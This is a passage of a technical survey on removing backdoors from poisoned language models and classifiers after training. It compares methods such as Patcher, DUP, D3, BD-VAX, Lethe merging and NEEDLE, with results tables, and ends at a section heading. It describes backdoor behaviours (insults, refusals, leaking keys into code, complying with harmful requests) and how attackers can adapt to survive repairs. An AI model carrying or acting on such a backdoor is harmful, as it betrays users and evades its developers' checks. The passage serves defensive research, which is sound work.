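The received model can serve as the reference for the KL penalty because the penalty covers only inputs without the trigger, where the attacker had to keep the model's behaviour normal to avoid discovery. In *Patcher*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker does not alter the user's own training examples, since poorer performance would raise suspicion. The attacker also trains the model to keep refusing harmful requests that lack the trigger. If the received model has some other fault on ordinary prompts, the penalty will preserve that too.

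This approach depends on the calibration set. If the set misses some of the model's abilities, the penalty does not register their loss. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) shows that a badly placed penalty can do little to prevent forgetting. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on financial and scientific questions, with a reverse KL penalty computed only on the answers to those questions. At low strengths, the model forgot as much of its other abilities as it did without the penalty. At higher strengths, it learned less of the new task and still did not recover the old abilities.

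The variety of the calibration set probably matters more than its size. *RA²* (2026), an unlearning method, protected general knowledge with 25 to 500 Wikipedia passages, keeping the total number of training presentations the same. The MMLU score was 56.0% with 25 passages, 56.6% with 500, and lowest with 250, at 52.9%. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) also found that moderately reducing the number of passages did little harm, but utility fell once the set became very small.

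Testing a repaired model on the calibration set hides losses on other inputs. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) examined models that had unlearned a topic and seemed to have kept everything else when tested on the same examples used to train retention. A broader test, with questions ranging from close to the removed topic to far from it, showed substantial losses.

The calibration set can also contain triggers, in which case the penalty discourages removing the backdoor. Suppose the received model gives the attacker's answer a probability of 0.99 on a triggered prompt, and a successful repair lowers this to 0.01. The forward KL for that prompt is 0.98 × ln 99 ≈ 4.5. If one calibration prompt in 100 contains the trigger, removing the backdoor adds 0.045 to the average penalty, which the repair can avoid by keeping the backdoor.

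*How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) warns that many defences assume a clean dataset, although stealthy poisoned examples can slip into it. It argues that when training is used to remove a backdoor, a few such examples can outweigh the forgetting that the clean ones cause. Gao and colleagues replaced 1% or 5% of their calibration examples with low-quality ones and saw hardly any effect, but low-quality examples are a much milder problem than examples with the trigger.

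Quantisation-conditioned backdoors are an exception, because the full-precision model that serves as the reference gives harmless outputs even on triggered inputs.

### Four kinds of constraint

A KL penalty limits changes to outputs, but a defender can also limit changes to the weights or to the activations, the values that pass between layers.

| Constraint | What the defender needs | Main weakness |
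|---|---|---|
| KL penalty on outputs | Harmless prompts | Protects only what the prompts bring out |
| Penalty on important weights | Harmless examples, used once | Relies on a small-change estimate that ignores pairs of weights |
| Penalty on plain distance | Nothing | Treats every weight as equally important |
| No effect on chosen activations | Activations from harmless inputs | Leaves few or no permitted edits in a real model |

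The best-known penalty on changing important weights is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced for networks that learn several tasks in sequence. EWC multiplies each weight's squared change by its entry on the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which measures the weight's importance. The penalty is proportional to Σᵢ Fᵢᵢ(Wᵢ − W₀ᵢ)², so it restricts important weights more than others. After computing the Fisher entries once, the defender no longer needs the old data.

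Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the work under the same title, comparing EWC with a plain distance penalty and with unconstrained training. They trained networks to recognize handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled or the images rotated differently for each task. Networks trained with EWC forgot much less than those trained without constraints, but learned new tasks slightly less efficiently.

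A null-space constraint is stricter. An edit Δ to a layer with weights W changes its output for incoming activations k from Wk to Wk + Δk, so the output stays exactly the same if Δk = 0. *AlphaEdit* (2024) collects the activations for knowledge worth preserving in a matrix K₀ and adjusts each edit so that ΔK₀ = 0.

Preserving ordinary outputs is harder when the activations to change resemble the protected ones. In a layer with two inputs and one output, if the activations (1, 1) are protected, only weight edits of the form (a, −a) leave their output unchanged. If the trigger produces activations of (1, 0), an edit with a = 1 changes its output by 1. If the trigger produces (1, 0.9), the same change requires a = 10, and an edit that large is more likely to disturb inputs that nobody protected. If the edit must stay small, the trigger's output hardly changes. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of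 Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) notes that this overlap limits how well such edits work in language models.

The protection is also only approximate in real models. Liu and colleagues found that, across 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit often disturbed the protected outputs more than MEMIT, an older method that uses only a penalty.

AlphaEdit also penalizes the size of each edit, and it seems to work mainly through this distance penalty rather than through the projection. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that on Llama-3-8B the projection left most edits nearly unchanged, and turning it off had little effect on edit quality. When the distance penalty was very weak, performance collapsed, and strengthening the penalty restored most of it. Making the projection stricter protected unrelated facts better, but many more edits failed.

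FisherEdit, a replacement for AlphaEdit, drops the projection and penalises changes to important weights, as EWC does. On a test of factual edits to Llama-3-8B, 99.9% of FisherEdit's edits succeeded, compared with 99.8% of AlphaEdit's. FisherEdit scored 75.7% for leaving neighbouring facts unchanged, a modest gain over AlphaEdit's 73.3%. FisherEdit estimates importance from 1,000 MMLU questions, so it may underestimate the importance of weights that matter only for other abilities.

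Removing a backdoor often means changing a broad behaviour, which may be harder under such constraints than changing a single fact. *Steer2Edit* (2026) adapted AlphaEdit to make LLaMA-2-7B-Chat refuse harmful requests while protecting its activations on harmless ones. The edit had almost no effect, and the paper concludes that null-space constraints are too restrictive for this purpose, but editing only one layer could also explain the result. When a repair edits several layers, an exact constraint on one layer's weights is not enough to keep ordinary outputs the same, because edits to earlier layers change the activations that reach it. Kim and colleagues' method includes a correction for this.

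### Patcher: a repair from one reported failure

Patcher combines a removal term with two KL penalties that use the received model as the reference. It targets backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. The defender has the weights, 150 harmful prompts, 150 harmless prompts, and one user report containing a prompt and the unsafe response to it. The defender doesn't know the trigger, or even whether there is one.

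Patcher first looks for the trigger in the reported prompt. It scores each token by how strongly the probability of the unsafe response depends on it, then uses a clustering algorithm to separate the high-scoring tokens, which are the suspected trigger, from the low-scoring ones. In the main tests, 81% to 91% of the tokens it picked belonged to the trigger, and it usually found more than 90% of the trigger's tokens.

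It then inserts the suspected trigger at random positions in the harmful prompts and trains the model to refuse them with and without the trigger. Two KL penalties keep the outputs close to the received model's, one on harmless prompts and the other on harmful prompts without the trigger. Gao and colleagues added the second because training on a stock refusal could make the model's behaviour too uniform and weaken its existing resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. The method has no distance penalty, but it trains only small matrices added to the weights (a technique called LoRA), which also restricts the possible changes.

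Gao and colleagues tested Patcher on copies of Llama-3.1-8B that they had fine-tuned on four tasks, with five attacks on each. The attack success rate fell from between 91% and 99% to 5% or less in all 20 cases, and accuracy on the task fell by one to five percentage points. On models without a backdoor, the repair lowered accuracy by at most two points, so it could also be used as a precaution.

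They also removed or altered parts of the method. These results are for SST-2, a task of labelling sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, where guessing scores about 50%. The ranges cover the five attacks:

| Version | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0–1% | 92–94% |
| No KL penalties | 1–5% | 49% |
| KL penalties without refusal training | 92–98% | 92–93% |
| L2 (squared-distance) penalty instead of KL | 0–2% | 49% |
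| KL penalties twice as strong | 1–3% | 82–93% |

Without the KL penalties, the repair removed the backdoor but reduced the model to guessing, and the backdoor survived with only the penalties. The L2 penalty preserved no more accuracy than no penalty, though Gao and colleagues report only one version, and a stronger one might have done better. Doubling the KL penalties lowered accuracy to 82% and 84% under two of the attacks. Stronger penalties should not lower accuracy, so the repair may be sensitive to how the terms are weighted.

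The harmless prompts came from a general question-and-answer collection and did not include the film-review task. The penalties still preserved the model's accuracy on that task, which suggests that a KL penalty can protect abilities beyond those in the calibration set. Most of the accuracy tests covered only the task the user had fine-tuned the model for, so they would miss losses on other tasks.

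Gao and colleagues also prove a bound on how much the repair can change the outputs. If the KL divergence, summed over a response, averages at most ε, and every response has at least m tokens, then the average change in the next-token distribution is at most √(ε/(2m)). Change here means total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that the two models give to any set of tokens. For ε = 0.5 and m = 25, the bound is 0.1. The guarantee covers only the calibration prompts.

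With 50 calibration prompts instead of 300, the ASR after the repair was 7% to 10%. Using 5,000 brought no clear further benefit. The method assumes that the attacker only poisoned the training data. An attacker who controlled the training itself could plant a backdoor without a trigger made of ordinary tokens, which Patcher's search would not find.

### DUP: pushing the outputs away from the backdoored model

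A backdoored model's answers to triggered inputs can also serve as examples of what the repaired model should not do. *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) first detects inputs that probably contain a trigger, then trains the model to answer them differently from the backdoored model. The defender has a small clean dataset and doesn't need a trusted model, but does need triggered inputs to detect, for instance among users' requests.

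The detector compares the activations for each input with those for clean examples. One score measures how far the activations lie from the clean ones in the three layers that best separate the categories. A second measures whether a single direction dominates the changes from layer to layer. If the combined score exceeds a threshold, DUP treats the input as poisoned. On SST-2, averaged over four attacks and four language models, the detector missed 10% of the triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 7% of the clean ones.

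For the repair, DUP freezes one copy of the received model as a teacher and trains another copy, the student, to minimise

−λ_asr × KL(student ‖ teacher) on flagged inputs + λ_acc × cross-entropy on clean inputs.

Because of the minus sign, the loss falls as the student's outputs move away from the teacher's. Cross-entropy is the usual training loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the correct label. The KL term doesn't limit how far the student can move, so the cross-entropy term is needed to keep the model usable. When Hu and colleagues removed the cross-entropy term, the attack success rate fell to zero but clean accuracy collapsed. When they removed the KL term instead, the backdoor remained.

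The full method reduced the attack success rate (ASR) on SST-2 to between 0% and 5.8% for all 16 combinations of attack and model. For a BERT backdoor triggered by a particular sentence structure, the ASR fell to 5.5% even though the detector missed 44% of the triggered inputs.

Clean accuracy after the repair ranged from 83.5% to 92.0%. On LLaMA-3.2-3B, it was about 90% for three of the four attacks, while a competing defence kept about 93% but left an attack success rate of 18% to 97%. This suggests that the repair lowers clean accuracy by roughly three percentage points. The cross-entropy term preserves the correct label on clean examples, but unlike a KL penalty on those examples, it does not keep the model's full set of probabilities close to their original values.

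Disagreeing with the teacher is a good removal term when there are only two labels, because a film review that isn't positive is negative. In open-ended text, almost any response, including gibberish, differs from the attacker's, so DUP would need something more to make a chatbot answer triggered prompts as if the trigger were absent.

### D3: moving as far from the starting weights as possible

In *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, Wei, Liu and Zha (2025) investigated why fine-tuning on clean images often leaves a backdoor in place. They measured the loss along a straight line from the backdoored weights to the fine-tuned ones. For three of the four attacks they examined, the backdoor was almost as strong in the fine-tuned weights as in the original backdoored ones. When they moved the weights further in the same direction, the backdoor weakened considerably while performance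 on clean images hardly changed, so fine-tuning had moved the weights in a useful direction but not far enough.

Their method, D3, therefore maximises the distance from the received weights, subject to a limit ε on the loss for clean examples. In practice, it minimises

−distance + λ × max(0, clean loss − ε).

D3 applies no penalty while the clean loss stays below ε = 0.1, which means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct labels is above e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90. To reduce overfitting to the few clean examples, D3 rewards distance only in the network's linear layers. It also keeps the overall size of those weights fixed, because otherwise multiplying them all by a large number would increase the distance, usually without changing the network's top choice.

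On CIFAR-10, with clean data equal to 5% of the training set, D3 lowered the average attack success rate over seven attacks from 96.9% to 0.5%, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 38.9%. Average clean accuracy rose from 91.0% to 91.9%, but only because three of the attacked networks started with damaged accuracy that any further training could improve. On the other four, D3 lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points.

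The strength of the clean-loss penalty controls the trade-off. These are averages over three attacks:

| λ | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 92.1% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 92.4% | 0.9% |
| 40 | 92.5% | 9.4% |

The distance penalty uses a short distance as a proxy for unchanged outputs. D3 doesn't need this proxy because it measures performance on clean data directly. Its removal term rewards a larger distance, because the defender does not know the trigger.

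Wei and colleagues justify this with an approximation like the one behind the Fisher cost. If the attacker trained the backdoor until its loss could fall no further, a small change to the weights can't lower that loss, and any rise grows with the square of the distance moved. Some directions may leave the backdoor untouched, so moving far doesn't guarantee its removal. The approximation still suggests that a strong distance penalty is a poor choice for a defender who fine-tunes on clean data without knowing the trigger, because it would keep the weights close to values where the backdoor works.

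D3 also depends more on its clean data than a method that stays close to the received model. When Wei and colleagues reduced that data from 5% to 1% of the training set, accuracy under one attack, BadNets, fell from 90.8% to 88.6%. A few thousand images can represent a ten-category task reasonably well, but no small dataset covers everything a language model can do. Moving a language model's weights as far from the original as the clean loss allows would therefore put abilities that the dataset doesn't cover at risk.

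D3 worked well against attackers who anticipated it. Wei and colleagues trained backdoored networks to sit in wide, flat regions of weight space, where the weights must move further to weaken the backdoor. In the hardest of these tests, attack success rates were 71% and 82% after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 1.2% and 2.7% after D3.

### Logit-Margin Repulsion: changing the scores for one label

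Some repairs deliberately change the outputs on clean inputs and try to preserve only the top choice. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* for image classifiers whose backdoor always produces the same label. A classifier computes a score, or logit, for each label and then converts the scores to probabilities. A trigger raises the score of the attacker's label above the rest, so their method lowers that score in advance.

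The defender looks for the backdoor's target label by training a copy of the network to get clean images wrong. This suppresses ordinary behaviour more than it suppresses the backdoor, so the suspect is the label with the highest average log-probability afterwards. The defender then returns to the received network and trains it on clean images from the other categories until the suspect label scores at least 3 points below the best alternative. The ordinary training loss excludes images of the suspect category at this stage, and a smaller margin of 0.5 keeps the correct label ahead in close cases. Finally, the defender zeroes the final-layer connections whose weights for the suspect label changed most, and briefly fine-tunes the network to recover accuracy on that label.

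A gap of 3 points makes the suspect label about 20 times less likely than the best alternative. Suppose "dog" is the suspect label, and the network originally assigned probabilities of 0.55 to "cat" and 0.45 to "dog" for an unclear picture. After the repair, "dog" gets at most 0.05. The forward KL is about 0.71, a large change in the output distribution, but the answer is still "cat", so the measured accuracy is the same.

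By that measure, the cost is low:

| Test | Clean accuracy before | After | ASR before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, average of 9 ordinary backdoors | 95.55% | 95.03% | 96.80% | 0.53% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs), average of 7 ordinary backdoors | 82.50% | 82.26% | 94.18% | 0.68% |
| CIFAR-10, 8-bit quantisation-conditioned backdoor | 91.62% | 91.15% | 99.73% | 0.47% |
| The same, trained with a clean teacher's outputs | 93.74% | 91.86% | 99.58% | 0.14% |

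As with D3, some accuracy losses were larger than the averages. Two of the nine CIFAR-10 networks gained accuracy, while three others lost about two percentage points each. The method also lowered accuracy by 1.9 percentage points when repairing the quantisation-conditioned backdoor that the attacker had trained with a clean teacher's outputs. EFRAP, a repair designed for quantised models, lost no accuracy against that backdoor and still reduced the ASR to 0.61%.

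## Retraining and merging: how much ability is lost in practice

Many repairs fine-tune the suspect model, or average its weights with another model's, without a KL penalty. They rely on clean examples and modest changes to preserve the model's abilities. Papers on these repairs often report very small losses of ability, but the size of the loss depends a good deal on which tests the researchers use and which model they start with.

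### Unlearning one backdoor can weaken others

A defender who knows a trigger can train the model to ignore it. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* tested whether this training also suppresses backdoors the defender doesn't know about. It used six base models with 1 to 8 billion weights, from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, each with eight backdoors. Every trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. The behaviours included switching to French, writing in capitals and outputting "MY NAME IS BOB".

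To remove one backdoor, the researchers trained the model on ordinary web text. They inserted that backdoor's trigger into 1% of the samples and left the text after it unchanged. The training took only 20 steps but covered about 84 million tokens.

In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did unlearning the uppercase or lowercase backdoor. Training on the same text without triggers left the attack success rates (ASRs) unchanged, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the effect. An untargeted backdoor stayed active until training had changed the model's activations in nearly the same way as removing that backdoor directly would have, and then its ASR fell sharply. Backdoors that output a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds. Because nearly all the triggers had the same form, the model may partly have learned to ignore any odd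 group of three words, which would not help against a different kind of trigger.

The paper states that all the models stayed within 0.5 points of their base checkpoints on MMLU, ARC-Easy (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage). Its own tables contradict this. These are the MMLU scores for four of the models, with the range over the eight removals in the last column:

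| Model | Base checkpoint | After planting | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 54.0% | 53.7–54.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.7% | 70.0% | 69.5–69.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 62.6% | 62.1–62.7% |
| Gaperon-8B | 43.3% | 50.0% | 49.5–49.9% |

The other two models provide little evidence. Gaperon-1B scored about 24% throughout, which is no better than guessing. Llama-3.2-1B has the same base scores as Qwen3-1.7B on all three tests, which looks like a copying error. Removal lowered its MMLU score from 36.4% to between 34.3% and 36.0%.

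Removing the backdoors therefore lowered scores by at most half a point in the four models in the table. The larger changes came earlier, during the 50 training steps that planted the backdoors. The paper attributes them to further training on web text, not to the backdoors. This is plausible because Qwen3-1.7B's ARC-Easy score rose from 68.1% to 72.6% while its other two scores fell. However, the paper does not report training a base model on clean text alone, which would have shown whether this explanation is right.

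The ability lost when planting a backdoor also matters to defenders, because the paper suggests that they could plant backdoors in a suspect model and then unlearn them, in the hope of removing an unknown one as well. The model would lose ability at both stages, and for a model like Qwen3-1.7B the total loss could be about six points on MMLU.

### Planting a known backdoor to catch an unknown one

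In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) turn a similar idea into a repair method called Locphylax. In their main tests, the backdoored model labels the sentiment of film reviews correctly but begins its answer with "Aha" when the attacker's trigger is present.

The defender first fine-tunes this model on clean examples mixed with prompts that contain two of the defender's own triggers, such as "Make life better". The model learns to answer both with "What can I say". An extra loss term trains the model to produce similar last-layer activations for the two triggers. Afterward, the attacker's trigger also tends to produce "What can I say", because the new association overwrites the old one.

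The defender then fine-tunes the model again, this time pairing the two known triggers with correct answers. This also removes the response to the attacker's trigger, which the defender has never seen.

Lin and colleagues looked for a shared mechanism by disabling attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, one at a time. In Qwen2.5-7B, the attacker's trigger depended most on layer 18 before the new backdoors were added and on layer 4 afterwards. The new triggers also depended on layer 4.

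Lin and colleagues tested Locphylax against three triggers (a word, a phrase and a paragraph) on each of three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. In all nine cases, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 88–100% to 9.2% or less. Accuracy on film reviews changed by −0.5 to +2.8 percentage points, and the average MMLU score rose from 63.4% to 63.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data left an average ASR of about 41% on Mistral-7B and 90% on the other two models. Locphylax was less effective when the trigger was a sentence structure instead of particular words, leaving an ASR of 23%. Lin and colleagues describe the defender's clean data only as a subset of the training data, without giving its size.

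Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, plant the known backdoors earlier, during instruction tuning (the training that teaches a base model to follow instructions). The defender does this tuning on data that an attacker has already poisoned, so the method, MB-Defense, is not fully post-hoc. The defender replaces 4% of that data with examples in which four short triggers, such as "mn", lead to strings of random words.

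Afterwards, the defender fine-tunes the model on 128 clean examples and on copies of them with the defensive triggers inserted. For the copies, the loss is lower when the model gives the normal response a higher probability than the random words.

Kim and Lee poisoned 20% of Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions with answers, using eight combinations of trigger and behaviour. MB-Defense lowered the attack success rate from 84–96% to at most 3.7% on Llama2-7B, and from 36–89% to at most 1.8% on Qwen3-8B.

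To measure utility, they gave the models 218 varied instructions and had GPT-4o judge whether each response followed them. The averages over the eight attacks on Qwen3-8B show a cost that multiple-choice tests could easily miss:

| Treatment of Qwen3-8B | Instructions followed | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no repair | 77.7% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on 128 clean examples | 84.9% | 46.9% |
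| Fine-mixing | 86.7% | 18.0% |
| MB-Defense | 79.8% | 0.5% |

Fine-mixing replaces a random half of the backdoored model's weights with those of a clean model obtained elsewhere, then fine-tunes the result on the same 128 examples. A copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on clean data followed 90.4% of the instructions.

MB-Defense seems to have made the poisoned Qwen3-8B slightly better at following instructions, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples improved it by five points more. Removing the backdoor more thoroughly thus appears to have left Qwen3-8B less able to follow instructions than ordinary fine-tuning did. This did not happen with Llama2-7B, where the repaired models followed 52.8% of instructions on average, compared with 49.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

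### Why some backdoors need a wide edit

Retraining changes weights throughout the model. *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026) found that the backdoor may not be stored in a few places that a defender could find and change instead to try to limit the damage.

Each layer of a language model has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's activations separately. Li and Kim poisoned LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, and then undid the resulting weight changes in one part of the model at a time:

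| Changes undone | Effect on the backdoor |
|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | Still works |
| MLP, all layers | Gone |
| MLP, fewer than 12 consecutive layers | Still works |
| MLP, 12 or more consecutive layers | Gone |
| MLP and attention together, 4 to 6 layers | Gone |

The backdoor also survived shuffling the MLP changes between layers. The paper concludes that many MLP layers redundantly store the link between trigger and behaviour, while attention amplifies the trigger's signal. It also suggests that any single layer can activate the backdoor, but this goes beyond the evidence. When the changes in 12 layers were undone, the remaining 20 poisoned MLPs were not enough to activate it.

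Redundancy makes a narrow repair unreliable, because the untouched layers can still produce the behaviour. A real defender also lacks the weights from before the attack, so they can't undo the changes exactly as Li and Kim did. They have to replace suspicious weights in many layers at once. The same MLPs also store facts the model needs, so a wider edit puts more knowledge at risk.

Li and Kim's repair, BD-VAX, looks for suspicious weights by planting further backdoors in copies of the suspect model. It has four steps:

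1. Make six pairs of copies. For each pair, take 500 clean examples and invent a trigger and a bad behaviour, such as an insult in response to "PurpleWolf". Fine-tune one copy on the clean examples alone and the other on the clean examples plus poisoned versions of them.
2. Subtract the weights of the clean copy from those of the poisoned one. This largely cancels whatever the two share, including the attacker's original backdoor, and leaves the changes that planting a backdoor requires.
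3. Score each MLP channel (a hidden unit with its incoming and outgoing weights) by how large these changes are and how consistent their direction is across the six pairs.
4. In the suspect model, reset the highest-scoring channels in every layer to random values, then fine-tune on about 200 clean examples.

If the attacker released only a LoRA adapter for a trusted model, the defender instead zeroes the suspicious parts of the adapter.

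The size of the changes mattered far more than their consistency. In one test against an adapter backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests, ranking by size alone left an attack success rate of 10.3%, while ranking by consistency alone left 77.0%. The combined score left 10.7%, with slightly better utility than size alone.

These are the average ASRs over five attacks when the defender could edit the whole model:

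| Model | Backdoor behaviour | No repair | Ordinary fine-tuning | BD-VAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Insults | 28.2% | 30.0% | 2.1% |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | Insults | 52.4% | 52.2% | 3.2% |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Refusals | 82.0% | 82.7% | 6.7% |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | Refusals | 84.8% | 87.8% | 26.5% |

Using BD-VAX requires a rough idea of what the backdoor does. Li and Kim used insult backdoors to identify which channels to reset. Resetting those channels also worked against other insult attacks, but it left a refusal backdoor with an attack success rate of 84%.

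They also varied the share of channels to reset in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, using one insult attack. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems:

| Channels reset in each layer | ASR | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 13.6% | 46.7% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 19.6% | 44.7% |
| 2% | 3.5% | 12.6% | 44.3% |
| 3% | 2.5% | 17.6% | 44.0% |
| 4% | 3.4% | 11.2% | 42.5% |
| 5% | 3.0% | 9.2% | 41.9% |

The first 1% of channels accounted for most of the reduction in ASR. Beyond 3%, the ASR stopped improving, while MMLU kept falling. The mathematics score was erratic but ended at less than half its value at 1%. As with noise, a defender without examples of the attack could not tell where to stop.

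Some models need a still wider edit. In Mistral-7B, resetting MLP channels was not enough, so Li and Kim also had to remove the backdoor from attention heads. With 40% of the adapter's MLP channels zeroed, the ASR was 53% when they also treated two heads and 8% when they treated eight.

### Merging with a clean model

A defender who has a clean model with the same architecture can average its weights with those of the suspect model. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues) considers a user who sends a pretrained model and some training data to an outside company for fine-tuning, and gets back a model that may contain a backdoor. The user still has the original model and data, so they can fine-tune a clean copy on 10% of the data with little compute and merge it with the returned model.

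The simplest merge is a weighted average:

W_merged = (1 − t) × W_suspect + t × W_clean,

where t is the clean model's share. Both models started from the same pretrained weights, W₀. Suppose the company's fine-tuning added a change a for the task in the user's clean data, a change e for some other useful skill, and a change b for the backdoor. If the clean copy learned roughly the same a, then

W_merged ≈ (1 − t)(W₀ + a + e + b) + t(W₀ + a) = W₀ + a + (1 − t)(e + b).

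The merge shrinks the backdoor and the other skill by the same factor. To see the effect on behaviour, imagine a customer-service model that learned to sort complaints, write in the company's style and obey a backdoor. Suppose each change adds 10 points to the score of the response it favours, the response needs more than 6 points to win, and the points change in proportion to the weights. The clean data covers only the sorting of complaints:

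| Clean model's share, t | Sorting complaints | Company style | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

With t = 0.3, all three behaviours remain. With t = 0.5, both the backdoor and the company style stop working. In a real model the thresholds differ, so some value of t may disable the backdoor and preserve the other skill, or do the reverse. Abilities from pretraining are safer because W₀ is in both models. For the same reason, merging would not remove a backdoor that was already in W₀.

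By default, Lethe uses a variant of this average that follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. It also adds dictionary definitions of keywords to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of merging alone and of the full method. The results below are for a task of labelling the emotion in Twitter messages, with 1,600 clean examples and an attack called CBA, whose backdoor needs several trigger words at once. Each cell gives accuracy on clean inputs, then the ASR:

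| Model | No repair | Merging alone | Merging and definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 94.6% / 74.9% | 94.1% / 4.7% | 95.0% / 3.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 91.3% / 100% | 92.8% / 12.9% | 93.0% / 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | 93.0% / 100% | 93.7% / 1.8% | 93.4% / 1.2% |

Merging seems to cause almost no loss of ability here, but the tests cover only the task in the clean data, the skill that merging preserves in the example above. Lethe has no results on MMLU or a similar broad exam. Chen and colleagues themselves warn that uncontrolled dilution can weaken features needed for the task.

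Accuracy on the same task can vary widely with the merging method. After the BadEdit attack on Llama-2, plain averaging gave 88.7% accuracy on the emotion task, and Lethe's default merging method gave 84.3%. TIES, which keeps only the largest weight changes from each model, gave 52.6%, possibly because it discarded useful smaller changes.

The definitions caused the largest loss in Lethe's chatbot tests. Merging alone lowered one DeepSeek-R1 model's share of good responses from 93% to 92%, while the full method, which adds the definitions, lowered it to 79%.

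An attacker who expects a merge can prepare for it by subtracting a clean model's weights from the backdoored ones. When Chen and colleagues simulated this on Llama-2, the attack succeeded 15.3% of the time after Lethe, up from 3.1% without the subtraction.

### Why the reported losses are small

A low learning rate is the most obvious explanation, but *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* reports benchmark scores for only one rate. In its other tests, lower rates made the training less effective at suppressing backdoors it did not target.

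Li and Kim found a similar pattern in CROW, the defence that penalises differences in activity between layers. Its developers used a learning rate of 0.001, five to ten times the usual rate for LoRA. CROW was much less effective at the usual rates, and ordinary fine-tuning at 0.001 also lowered the ASR considerably. So a low rate probably preserves abilities, but it also preserves backdoors, and none of these papers measures both effects over a range of rates.

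Fine-tuning can reduce general ability even at a low learning rate. Ordinary fine-tuning on 200 clean examples, at a learning rate of 0.00001, lowered LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's MMLU score by 1.8 points. The full BD-VAX repair, which also resets channels, lowered it by 2.7 points, so fine-tuning may account for most of that loss.

There is better evidence that the choice of clean data matters. When Chen and colleagues replaced their 1,600 real examples with 1,600 written by GPT-5, accuracy after the repair fell from 92.9% to 86.2%, and the attack success rate rose from 3.1% to 6.7%. Lethe's losses therefore look small partly because the repair used real examples from the user's own task, which someone who downloads a model from a public hub may not have.

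The evidence is mixed on whether training a small adapter preserves more ability than training the whole model. When Chen and colleagues trained Lethe's clean model with LoRA, average accuracy after merging was 88.7%, practically the same as the 88.0% they got with full training. In Li and Kim's tests on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, repairing a backdoored adapter left the MMLU score unchanged, while repairing the whole model lowered it by 2.7 points. But the adapter repair was an easier task, because the backdoor was entirely in the adapter and the trusted model's weights stayed frozen. The result therefore doesn't show that a small adapter could remove a backdoor from the main weights with as little loss of ability.

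Averages over benchmarks also hide some damage. In the BD-VAX test where the MMLU score fell by 2.7 points, the average over eight other benchmarks, mostly of common sense and reading, rose.

The measured loss also depends heavily on which model is used as the baseline. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat scored 23.0% on GSM8K before the insult attack, 13.6% after it, and 17.6% after repair with BD-VAX. The repaired model therefore scored four points higher than the one the defender received, but more than five points lower than the original. The defender never sees the original, so the four-point gain is the relevant figure for deciding whether to use the repair. As with D3, though, the repair probably produces such a gain only if the attack has damaged the model first.

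## Cutting a backdoor direction or neurons out of the weights

A defender who can find the part of the network that carries the backdoor can calculate a change to the weights that disables that part, instead of retraining the whole model. The part may be a direction in the model's activations or a small set of neurons. How much the change damages the model's ordinary behaviour depends on how much that behaviour relies on the same part.

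### How NEEDLE finds the backdoor direction

Kim and colleagues' method, NEEDLE, edits what each layer adds to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that a language model keeps for each token. A direction is a pattern in these numbers. If b is a direction of length 1 and h is an activation, the projection bᵀh measures how strongly the pattern is present in h.

Earlier work had shown that a single direction can control a behaviour. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that deleting one direction from a chat model's activations effectively stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and that adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones.

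To find a backdoor direction, NEEDLE runs 100 ordinary prompts through the model, with and without the trigger. At each layer, it averages the activations over all the tokens of the responses, which gives a triggered mean μₜ and an ordinary mean μₒ. It then subtracts μₒ from μₜ, removes the part of the difference parallel to μₒ, and scales the rest to length 1 to get the direction b.

Averaging over the whole response is important. When Kim and colleagues estimated b from only the last token of the prompt, removing it from Gemma-3-4B left the attack success rate (ASR) at 100%. They also identified the words that each direction makes more likely. These included "stupid" and "idiots" for the backdoor that insults the user, and "KEY" and "PRIVATE" for the one that inserts a secret key into code.

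### Why removing the direction alone makes a model less safe

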